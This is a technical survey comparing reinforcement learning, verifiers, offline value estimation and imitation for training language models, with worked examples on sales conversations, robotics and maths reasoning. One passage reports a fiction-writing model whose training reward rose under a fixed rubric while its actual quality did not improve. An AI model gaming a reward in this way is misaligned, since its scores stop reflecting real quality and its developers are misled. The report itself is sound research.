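Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model can learn a simple scoring rule from relatively few comparisons, even if its network is as large as the policy's. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that scores best under this rule, so the whole procedure searches only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline training searches all policies. If offline training could restrict its search in the same way, the two methods would perform equally well again, but reinforcement learning is the most convenient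 way the researchers know to impose this restriction.

A policy is harder to learn than a reward model, even though the theorem treated it as just another scoring function. A reward model scores only the finished text, while a policy's probability for the next token has to reflect everything that could follow, which makes it more like a Q-value than a reward. A simple formula converts Q-values into a policy, but getting either one from rewards requires reinforcement learning.

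If this account is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two experiments. The first limited summaries to two words, so that writing required almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a particular human-written one. A checker would have to memorise the human summary for each post, and a policy with the same knowledge could write it out. Online training gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline training helped slightly.

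Both results fit the prediction, but the experiments changed more than the gap in difficulty between writing and checking. Two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. The ROUGE-L reward model scored summaries without access to the human-written version, so it may have been inaccurate. A smaller reward model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as a larger one, which supports the idea that checking summaries is simple.

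The account also predicts that online training's advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10–12 points across the range they tested.

The information puzzle often doesn't arise in mathematics, because an answer key provides new information about every attempt. Reinforcement learning can then benefit from these new labels as well as from how simple the answers are to check.

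### Evidence from other tasks

The gap can be measured without any training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compare the average quality of a model's responses with the quality of the one it picks from N of its own. If the pick is better on average, the model can recognise quality that it doesn't reliably produce. In their tests on short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the pick was better on average from N = 2 upwards. The advantage grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

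Factual knowledge shows a similar pattern. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught new facts to several families of models and found that they could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed after enough exposure to the data, which is consistent with the argument about unlimited data.

A model can also write the checker. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model created training problems for reinforcement learning. It could supply either an answer to each problem, which required solving it correctly, or rules for checking an answer. Accuracy on held-out problems rose faster with the rules. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning using a 20-billion-parameter verifier with SFT on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning performed better, particularly in mathematics, where SFT made the model worse.

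However, a checker can stop working as the model's attempts change during training. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction, using a fixed list of criteria to score its stories. The training reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its original version did not improve consistently. Training worked better when the model compared pairs of stories and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. Human judges then preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed verifier became less reliable as the policy improved, while one trained alongside the policy became more accurate.

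### Copying solutions that vary in length

A separate argument for rewards doesn't assume that checking is easier to learn than writing. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a model can learn to use a budget of H tokens with and without a verifier. The verifier-free learner imitates n correct solutions from an expert. The verifier-based learner receives n attempts by the base model (the model before fine-tuning), each with a reward label, and never sees the expert's solutions.

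Under this division, one-round RFT that filters only for correct answers counts as verifier-free, because although a verifier selects the solutions, the model is then trained to imitate quick and slow ones alike.

Setlur and colleagues use what they call a bi-level reward to favour quick solutions. Each token earns 0 until the model reaches the correct answer, and 1 from then on. With a budget of 100 tokens, a model that reaches the answer at token 11 earns 90, one that reaches it at token 91 earns 10, and one that never reaches it earns 0.

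Their result depends on two properties of the base model. One is heterogeneity, the variance of the reward across attempts at the same problem. Suppose one model always reaches the answer at token 51 and earns 50. Another reaches it at token 11 half the time, earning 90, and at token 91 the other half, earning 10. Its average reward is also 50, but with a standard deviation of 40. Imitating all of the second model's correct solutions would reproduce the slow ones too, whereas training on the rewards can favor the fast ones.

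Anti-concentration means that the base model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average by a clear margin. Setlur and colleagues define this chance as

c = P( reward ≥ mean + σ√κ ),

where σ is the standard deviation and κ limits how far the expert may differ from the base model. With κ = 0.5, the uneven model has to earn at least 50 + 40 × 0.71, or about 78. Half its attempts do, so c is 0.5. A weak model that earns 90 once in a thousand attempts and 0 otherwise has a c of only 0.001. For a set of problems, the theory uses the lowest c of any problem.

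### The rates and a worked example

Setlur and colleagues measure loss as the reward a learner gives up relative to the best permitted expert. For a highly heterogeneous base model, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

verifier-free loss ≥ H/√n in the worst case

verifier-based loss ≤ H/(cn).

The verifier-free result holds because a learner with a limited sample can't distinguish between experts that behave almost identically. With n solutions, two such experts can still differ in expected reward by about σ/√n, which scales as H/√n if σ is proportional to H. No imitation method can avoid a loss of this size for every such expert.

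For the verifier-based result, Setlur and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm that first trains a verifier on the n labelled attempts. The verifier's average error on the base model's attempts is of order H/n. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across all verifiers that fit the labels about equally well. To bound the algorithm's loss, they compare this policy with one that produces only the base model's above-average attempts. The comparison policy produces each of these attempts at most 1/c times as often as the base model does, so the verifier's average error grows by at most the same factor.

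If H = n = 4,096 and c is treated as a constant, the verifier-free loss is 4,096/64 = 64 and the verifier-based loss is 4,096/4,096 = 1. A loss of 64 is equivalent to reaching every answer 64 tokens later. If H and n both rise to 16,384, the losses become 128 and 1, so the gap grows with the square root of the budget.

The growth partly reflects the choice of reward, whose maximum also rises with H. As a share of that maximum, the verifier-free loss falls from 1.6% to 0.8% in this example. The choice of reward also explains why the result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' bound for imitation. Under the bi-level reward, their bound is also of order H/n for an expert whose solutions never vary, and imitation falls behind only when they do.

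### Tests on synthetic tasks and mathematics

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic task with GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The model read five numbers and had to write five others in a row, following a hidden rule. The verifier-free method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitated correct responses sampled from the base model. The verifier-based method, REINFORCE, used rewards from a trained verifier. With 1,024 training examples, SFT fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew, while REINFORCE nearly matched the expert until the budget became large and the verifier made more mistakes. With a less heterogeneous base model, SFT did better than REINFORCE.

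The larger tests used Meta's Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. For SFT, Setlur and colleagues joined several wrong solutions to a correct one so the model would learn to revise its work. The verifier-based alternative was best-of-N, in which the base model writes N separate solutions and a trained verifier picks one. With 16,384 training examples, best-of-N used test-time tokens eight times as efficiently as SFT. With 4,096 test-time tokens, it used training data six times as efficiently.

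They also tested S1, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating reasoning from Google's Gemini. At equal token budgets, S1 did worse than a method that used a trained verifier to choose among short solutions. These solutions were up to 512 tokens long on MATH problems and up to 1,024 on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

The base models had the properties the theory requires, at least on average. With κ = 0.5, about a quarter of correct solutions cleared the anti-concentration threshold, on both easy and hard problems. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, SFT beat best-of-N on problems with low heterogeneity, where the base model's rewards varied little, and lost on problems with high heterogeneity. High heterogeneity was more common, so best-of-N won overall.

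### How far the result reaches

The lower bound describes the worst case. For any imitator, some expert and reward produce a loss of this size, but a particular expert may be much easier to copy, as on the low-heterogeneity problems in MATH.

The theorem also covers only experts close to the base model. κ limits the average squared relative difference between the probabilities that the expert and the base model assign to whole solutions. A much stronger teacher, such as R1 when a small model learns from it, can far exceed this limit. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the success of distillation, and it is most relevant to developers who collect demonstrations from the model they are training.

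The mathematics experiments show the value of a verifier more clearly than the value of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and can use the verifier while answering the test question, whereas a model trained with GRPO has to answer without it. Setlur and colleagues chose best-of-N, which they describe as a single step of policy improvement, because reinforcement learning required too much compute at large token budgets. Their SFT baseline may also have been weak, since it taught the model to write wrong solutions before the right one. Only the synthetic task compares imitation with reinforcement learning directly.

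Some of the benefit may not require a verifier either. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own rollouts so that the rollouts' overall statistical features resemble those of reference texts. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with a verifier. The method still requires reference texts, which provide the standard of comparison that the SFT variant with equally weighted negative examples lacked.

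### When the base model almost never succeeds

The verifier-based guarantee contains the factor 1/c, which becomes very large on hard problems. If about a quarter of correct solutions clear the threshold, c is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. At 40% accuracy, c is 0.1, and the loss of 1 in the worked example becomes 10. At 4% accuracy, the loss becomes 100, which is worse than the verifier-free figure of 64. If the base model never solves a problem, c is zero and there is no guarantee.

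GRPO has the same difficulty in practice. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts will contain a success, and the others produce no update. *POPE* (2026) defines a problem as hard if pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, stays near zero even for large k. It reports that training stalls on such problems while the model becomes more reliable on easy ones. Larger batches and longer training don't fix this.

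*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four reinforcement learning methods on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. None ever received a reward, and all finished with a success rate of zero. Two methods, which trained for about five times as long as the others, estimated the value of intermediate steps by sampling continuations. This didn't help, because a step has no measurable value if every continuation fails. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four methods succeeded.

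Partial credit can help a model start learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that had to pass a set of tests. Training failed when the model earned a reward only for passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started, but progress soon levelled off. The best results came from starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward.

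This approach still needs attempts that earn some credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. After 146 steps, the average reward was about 0.18, slightly below its level at step 16, and the model had not learned to fix any new bugs. Its developers had stabilized the training, but the model still had too few successful attempts to learn from.

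Even when attempts earn credit, a good verifier may add little. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 problems about diagnosing failures in model training, with a program that gave partial credit. On the hard problems, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations reached a score of 0.785, while fifteen steps of GRPO from the base model raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. That was a very short run, but 60 steps of GRPO after SFT also added just 0.0022, which was indistinguishable from no change. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every sample, which probably left GRPO with little to learn from.

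## The case for value estimates: long tasks, mixed data and a few decisive steps

A shop with thousands of recorded sales conversations has many good and bad attempts to learn from, but each new attempt takes up a customer's time. Offline reinforcement learning can estimate the value of actions from the recordings and then favour those with the highest estimates. Supporters argue that this gets more out of the recordings than copying them does.

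In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out when offline reinforcement learning should do better than imitation. They compared the two methods on the same kinds of recorded data, first in theory and then on mazes, simulated robots and video games. None of these tasks involves language, so applying the results to language models takes further argument.

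### Coverage and caution

Recordings help only if they contain the actions that a good policy needs. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues use a coverage coefficient from Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*:

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states s and actions a.

Here d*(s, a) is the fraction of the best policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the same fraction for the recorded steps. If asking about budget at a certain point makes up 4% of the best policy's replies but 2% of the recorded ones, the ratio d*/μ there is 2. C* is 1 if the recordings come from the best policy, and infinite if they leave out something that policy does.

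Learning values from recordings carries a particular risk. Suppose that one salesperson once insulted a customer and still made the sale. The only record of that action shows a reward of 1, so a naive learner would rate insults highly. Conservative value estimation subtracts a penalty b, which is larger for actions with fewer recordings:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + average of max Q̂(s′, a′) over the recorded next states s′.

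The hats mark estimates made from the data, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. With a suitable penalty, the estimated value of a state is, with high probability, no higher than the reward the learned policy gets from that state. The policy therefore favors actions that did well repeatedly in the data over actions that did well once by chance.

The theory also assumes that the total reward of an attempt is at most 1, which holds for an outcome reward of 0 or 1.

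### The two guarantees

Let |S| be the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of recorded steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kumar and colleagues proved that the expected reward lost relative to the best policy is at most

imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N.

The term (C* − 1)H/2 bounds how far the demonstrators fall short of the best policy. More data don't reduce it, because the imitator would still copy the same behaviour. The term |S|H/N is the copying error. If an attempt lasts about H steps, N steps make up N/H attempts, so the copying error is |S| divided by the number of attempts. For a fixed number of attempts, this error doesn't grow with the horizon, which agrees with Foster and colleagues' result for imitation.

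With 50 states and a horizon of 20, the bounds are:

| Recorded steps | C* | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Imitation has the better bound for perfect data, but the two bounds cross at a C* of only about 1.01.

These numbers are guaranteed upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller. If the recorded salespeople differ from the best policy only in their small talk, an imitator with a bound of 0.51 may lose almost nothing. Once C* passes 1.1, the imitation bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it gives no information. The bounds therefore show where imitation lacks a guarantee, but not that it does badly there.

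### Perfect demonstrations

When C* is exactly 1, value estimates can't help in general. Kumar and colleagues proved that every learning method has a loss of at least order |S|H/N for some task and expert. Imitation already achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

The loss comes entirely from states missing from the recordings. Suppose a customer asks whether a mattress can go on a boat, and no recorded customer did. The imitator has nothing to copy, and a learner with value estimates also has to guess, because the right answer can't be worked out from the rewards in other conversations. Doing better than guessing requires an extra assumption, for example that similar questions call for similar answers.

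Real expert data rarely have a C* of exactly 1, however, because human experts make occasional mistakes and the starting conditions may change between recording and use. For example, if the recordings come from customers who visited the shop but the model serves people who write in online, C* exceeds 1 even if every recorded reply was the best possible.

### Conditions that favour value estimates

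Long tasks with a single outcome reward favour value estimates because the imitation bound grows faster with the horizon than the bound for value estimates. At a C* of 1.01 and a horizon of 20, both bounds are 0.11. At a horizon of 80, with everything else unchanged, the imitation bound is 0.44 and the bound for value estimates is 0.24.

A task can also favour value estimates if only a few of its steps are decisive. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many actions reduce future reward by at most ε/H compared with the best one, for some small ε, while the remaining actions are clearly worse. All other states are critical. A robot crossing an open area can take many routes, but it must aim precisely at a narrow doorway. On a cliff edge, every step is critical. In the mattress shop, the choice of mattress matters far more than the order of the opening pleasantries. A maths solution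 may likewise depend on one step.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a suitable offline reinforcement learning method has at least as good a guarantee as imitation, up to constants, if an attempt has H steps and at most 1 in H is critical, or about one per attempt. In each non-critical state, the method uses rewards to quickly find an acceptable action and settles on it, while an imitator repeats the recorded mistakes as often as people made them. In critical states, the two methods do equally well. But the proof assumes that the recordings contain every action in every state many times, which is impossible for any collection of conversations.

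Noisy recordings can be better than expert ones for offline reinforcement learning, because they include actions that lead to failure, which the model can learn to avoid. A developer can easily produce such recordings by training a model through imitation, letting it attempt tasks and keeping the failures.

Kumar and colleagues derived a bound on the loss from noisy data that cover everything the best policy does more than rarely. The bound is of order √H, where H is the number of steps in the task, against H for imitation of the same number of expert steps. Both bounds exceed the maximum loss of 1 for any task longer than one step, so the result compares only how they grow with task length. It doesn't establish that noisy data give a lower loss on any particular task.

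### Stitching

Value estimates can also combine good parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. Suppose the recordings include these two conversations of five replies each:

| Reply | Ana, with an irritated customer | Ben, with a calm customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apologises for the long wait | Skips the greeting |
| 2 | Asks about the bad back, and the customer relaxes | Asks bluntly what is wrong, and the customer explains |
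| 3 | Recommends a mattress that is too soft | Recommends a firm mattress |
| 4 | Gets the warranty wrong | Explains the warranty |
| 5 | Presses for a decision and loses the sale | Offers a trial and makes the sale |

Neither conversation is good throughout, but after the second reply both reach the same state, with a calm customer who has described a bad back. The best way to treat a new irritated customer is therefore to follow Ana for two replies and then Ben for three.

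RFT would discard Ana's conversation and copy Ben's, including the brusque opening that an irritated customer might not forgive. Learning values works backwards from the sale. Ben's last reply led to a reward of 1, so if we ignore the penalty for rare actions, the state before it is worth 1, and so is each earlier state back to the calm customer. Ana's second reply also led to the calm customer, so its Q-value is 1 even though her conversation earned nothing. Her third reply led only to failure, so its Q-value is 0.

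Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, explain stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings, with a maze in which two recorded paths cross but neither runs from the start to the goal. Labelling each recording with its outcome, then giving an imitator the outcome to aim for, doesn't solve this problem. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) gives a minimal example with two recordings of three states each. One goes from s₀ through s₂ to a dead end, and the other goes from s₁ through s₂ to the goal. The imitator's training data therefore contains no attempt that starts at s₀ and reaches the goal.

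Complete good attempts may be very rare in practice. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline reinforcement learning to scheduling, argues that no dataset of practical size is likely to contain a fully optimal attempt. If a task has five decisions with four options each, random choices produce the one best sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, but they get any given decision right a quarter of the time. Stitching can't supply an action that is missing from the data, though. If no salesperson ever offered a trial, a conservative learner has no evidence for rating that offer highly.

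An alternative that takes less compute is to estimate values for the recorded behaviour and improve the policy only once. This can go wrong because the estimates assume the old behaviour will continue. Suppose calming an irritated customer makes a sale possible, but only one salesperson in ten then gives good advice. If good advice sells 80% of the time and bad advice never does, calming the customer has an estimated value of 0.08. An immediate discount that sells 30% of the time looks better. With repeated improvement, the policy first learns to give good advice, which raises the value of calming the customer to 0.80.

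### Mazes, robot arms and Atari games

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the recordings. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot walked through a maze. In another, a simulated robot arm opened a drawer and picked up an object inside, sometimes after removing an obstruction. The table gives success rates in per cent:

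| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | not reported |
| Medium maze, varied starting points in the data | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | not reported |
| Open drawer, grasp object | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Same, with another drawer in the way | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Same, with an object in the way | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

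In a larger maze, neither method got above about 5%. In the medium maze, tuned CQL clearly beat imitation only when the recordings started from many places and the test started from one, which makes C* greater than 1. The pattern was the same in a simpler grid world, where imitation did best on perfect data and offline reinforcement learning did better when the starting points differed.

The robot-arm results look the most impressive, and the jump from 33.2% to 92.4% on the easiest drawer task came from two changes. Switching from imitation to tuned CQL on expert data added about 19 points, and replacing the expert recordings with an equal number of noisy ones added another 40. The noisy recordings included many failures, so most of the gain came from data that plain imitation isn't designed to use. Running RFT on the same noisy recordings would show how much of the gain requires value estimates.

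The Atari experiments covered seven games with up to 27,000 steps per attempt. Tuned CQL beat imitation on five of them, using the same expert data. The simple average of the normalised scores was 76 for imitation and 92 for tuned CQL. When early, mostly random play replaced half of the expert data, CQL averaged 109 and the method that improves the policy only once averaged 55. Results varied greatly between games. On Asterix, imitation scored 41, tuned CQL scored 80 and CQL with the mixed data scored 158. Imitation did best on Q*bert, where the corresponding scores were 121, 99 and 89.

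CQL's results depended heavily on tuning. Untuned, it was often no better than imitation and sometimes much worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without any new attempts, by watching how its value estimates changed during training. They gave imitation an advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training, which a developer with only recordings couldn't identify.

### Studies that favour imitation

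Earlier experiments had often favored imitation. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded people controlling robot arms remotely. In a task of placing a square nut on a rod, an imitator with a memory of earlier steps succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 5% for CQL and 50% for BCQ, another offline method. Imitation without memory still succeeded 79% of the time, so memory doesn't explain the whole gap.

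They also built a test that should have suited offline reinforcement learning. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one success, placing a can in a bin, and one failure, throwing the can outside it. Imitation without memory copied both kinds of attempt and still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 45% for BCQ and 6% for CQL. A method that combined memory with value estimates had the highest success rate, 75%.

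The result reversed when the recordings came from machines. On a simple lifting task, BCQ scored 91% and the imitator with memory 71%. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people's actions depend on things outside the current observation, such as what they did a moment ago. A value estimate based only on the current observation can't account for that. Kumar and colleagues' results on human data fit this pattern. On four tasks with a simulated hand, tuned CQL beat imitation on one, trailed it on another and roughly tied with it on a third, and both failed on the fourth. Value estimates may have the same problem with sales conversations, which people also produce, although a language model's input at least includes everything said so far.

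The comparison also depends on the quality of the imitation baseline. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) built stronger imitators than earlier benchmarks had used. On a pen-turning task, their best imitator scored 2,586 and the best offline reinforcement learning method scored 1,420. On a hammering task, however, the offline method scored 496 and every imitator scored below zero. Training the imitators on only the better half of the demonstrations often improved their results.

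Kumar and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to differences in the recorded data. On simulated walking and running tasks, where the data include complete attempts that go well, filtered imitation roughly matches offline reinforcement learning. Most forms of imitation fail on mazes that require stitching, but an imitator given a well-chosen goal can solve them, because reaching a series of goals already divides the task into parts.

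Imitation can also use written feedback on flawed demonstrations. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) takes this approach and matches or beats several offline methods on robot tasks. Those methods received the feedback only as numbers, so the richer labels may explain part of the advantage.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

Theory favours value estimates on long tasks, but long tasks also make them hardest to learn. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), including Kumar and Levine, trained standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. All three offline methods and an imitation baseline failed completely on the hardest of the four robot tasks. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%, and larger networks didn't fix this.

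Errors build up in value estimates because each one is trained on the next. An error near the end of a task passes back to the step before, which adds its own error. Park and colleagues tested this with a combination lock in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With 4,096 steps, ordinary value learning forms a chain of 4,096 estimates, but training each estimate on the one 64 steps ahead shortens the chain to 64. The version with the shorter chain had much smaller errors, and its performance fell less as the lock got longer.

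The same change helped on many of the robot tasks. Only a method that also broke the policy's work into subgoals made real progress on all four, though it didn't master them. Treating each reply as one action similarly shortens a conversation, from 200 tokens to five turns.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon by training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. This could happen if a question in the first reply helps only in the fifth and each segment covers three replies. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depends more on how the learner turns its value estimates into a policy, and on how well that policy handles new states, than on how good the estimates are.

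### Levine's argument for language models

In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release, Sergey Levine argues that a pretrained language model is best understood as a model of people, since it predicts what they will type. It doesn't pursue a goal by itself, but offline reinforcement learning could add one, using records of people who already do the task, such as teachers, salespeople and support staff.

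In Levine's main example, which resembles the one with Ana and Ben, one support worker is good with angry customers and another with display drivers. An agent using value estimates could combine their strengths and solve a case that neither worker could. Levine also distinguishes using value estimates from training a model on people's preferences between replies. ChatGPT rarely asked clarifying questions, although a question that seems unhelpful by itself can lead to a better result several turns later.

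The same recordings can also be used to train agents for different goals. In one experiment that Levine describes, an agent asks questions to work out which picture another speaker has in mind. The researchers trained it three times on identical data with different rewards, adding penalties for questions that drew yes-or-no or other uninformative replies. Ordinary imitation of those data would have produced the same questioning behavior each time.

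Three features of language limit how well the theory applies. First, the number of possible actions is enormous, since a 40-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10²⁰⁰ forms. Second, almost every state in a set of conversations appears only once, so a penalty based on counts is useless and bounds that depend on the number of states, |S|, are too loose to be informative. Third, a network has to generalise between similar conversations, which the theory of Kumar and colleagues doesn't cover.

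Text is also deterministic within a reply, which makes coverage easier to guarantee when the recordings come from the model itself. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. With a total reward between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since r is never negative, Z is at least 1, so no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. That factor is 7.4 for β = 0.5 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

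This argument fails for conversations with customers, because a customer's replies aren't deterministic. Liu (2026) proved a weaker guarantee in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*. Under that guarantee, an event with probability p under the best policy may have a probability in the data proportional only to a higher power of p. If that power is 2, an event that occurs in 1% of the best policy's conversations could occur in about 0.01% of the recorded ones, ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't cover recordings of people, because the starting model didn't produce them.

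Determinism makes stitching harder as well. Since the state includes all the earlier text, two conversations that begin differently never reach exactly the same state. A learner can treat Ana's calm customer and Ben's as the same only if it recognises what they have in common. Levine expects pretraining to provide this ability, because a model that predicts what people will write needs some representation of their mood.

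This strong prior is the third difference, and it also helps imitation. The imitator that Kumar and colleagues analysed acts at random in a state it has never seen, whereas a pretrained model can usually write a sensible reply. Levine leaves open how far pretraining reduces the amount of data needed. When the essay appeared, the available methods had worked with tens of thousands of conversations, but some tasks might have only a handful. Levine also does not assume that existing algorithms can handle the hidden part of the state, such as speakers' private thoughts, on a large scale.

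Researchers have since built such systems. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains estimates of Q and V from an agent's recorded steps. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) pretrains a value model on offline data before using it in online training.

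## Mathematics: the methods compared on the same problems

Mathematics allows a fairly direct test of the three views, because every method can use the same problems and the same program to check the answers. If reinforcement learning does better under these conditions, its advantage has to come from how it uses a model's attempts. It might gain from sampling new attempts as the model improves, from pushing the model away from wrong answers, or from finding the steps that decided the outcome.

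### Learning from a model's own correct answers

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate these effects in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, with worked solutions. They then ran SFT on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B with growing numbers of these solutions.

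The test error fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic problems. At these rates, halving the error would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and about a million times as much on MATH.

To test RFT, Setlur and colleagues next drew 100 solutions per problem from the SFT model, kept up to four different correct ones, and trained the original DeepSeek model on them. This worked as well as SFT on twice as many synthetic problems. Some of the benefit came from having several solutions to each problem, but RFT still outperformed SFT by more than 1% when each problem had only one. The student therefore learned more from its own solutions than from those of much stronger models. This is probably because the pretrained model already gives its own kind of solution a higher probability, so it can fit such solutions without memorising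 them.

The gains levelled off when Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and raised the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, and on GSM8K the error eventually rose. They attribute this to spurious steps, meaning wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her $30. The model correctly concluded that she needs another $5, but one of its steps was that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, so imitation teaches the model the mistaken doubling. To test whether spurious steps cause harm, they inserted steps that usually led to failure into correct solutions. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model.

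### The first pit

Wrong answers might help a model unlearn such steps. The obvious way to use them is ordinary DPO, which pairs a complete right solution with a complete wrong one. It favours every step of the right solution, including Betty's 200 dollars, and disfavours every step of the wrong one, including its correct arithmetic. As the number of problems grew, DPO did not improve on SFT, even after tuning.

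Setlur and colleagues instead looked for the step in a wrong solution after which the model was unlikely to reach the right answer. To estimate Q, they restarted the model after each step and measured how often it still answered correctly. The step with the lowest estimate, or the earliest such step if several tie, is the "first pit". They then trained on pairs, each containing a correct solution and a wrong solution cut off at its first pit.

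In the counting rollout, the model found 33 multiples of 3 and then wrongly subtracted twenty. Suppose it succeeds 25% of the time from the prompt, 50% of the time after finding the 33, and 5% of the time after subtracting twenty. A step's advantage is the change in this success rate, so the correct count has an advantage of +0.25 and the subtraction has an advantage of −0.45. GRPO would give both steps an advantage of −0.58.

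In practice, Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of five continuations would succeed. The success rates in the example then become 76%, 97% and 23%, and the advantages become +0.21 and −0.74. Estimates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample, so a few continuations are enough to show that a step is safe.

This per-step version of DPO matched SFT trained on eight times as many synthetic problems, and it also beat RFT on both benchmarks. At these slow scaling rates, however, eight times the data reduces the error by only about 27% on GSM8K (8^−0.15 ≈ 0.73) and 10% on MATH (8^−0.05 ≈ 0.90). For example, an error rate of 30% on GSM8K would fall to about 22%, and an error rate of 60% on MATH would fall to about 54%.

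The saving is also in the number of problems needed, not in computation. Setlur and colleagues used eight wrong solutions per problem. If each solution had six steps and each step needed five continuations, one problem would require 240 continuations. The comparison therefore kept the problems and the verifier the same, but not the number of samples.

### Why the pairs amount to reinforcement learning

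Setlur and colleagues proved that an idealised form of their method is equivalent to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. In this form, the two steps of a pair follow the same earlier text, and step a beats step b with probability σ(A(a) − A(b)), where A is the advantage. Write π₀ for the SFT model and β for the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from it. DPO fits these pairs perfectly when

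β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] = A(a) − A(b),

which means that π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · e^(A(a)/β).

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning imitates the SFT model's own steps, but gives each one a weight of e^(A/β). It maximises

Σ π₀(a) · e^(A(a)/β) · log π(a),

and the policy that does so is the same one. With β = 0.5, the correct count in the first version of the example has a weight of 1.65 and the faulty subtraction 0.41. Both weights are positive, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so the faulty step loses ground.

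The method Setlur and colleagues ran only approximates this, because the correct solution in a pair usually doesn't begin with the same steps as the wrong one. The result still connects the experiment to the third view, because the gain came from estimating the value of individual steps. They estimated those values by sampling and never trained a value model.

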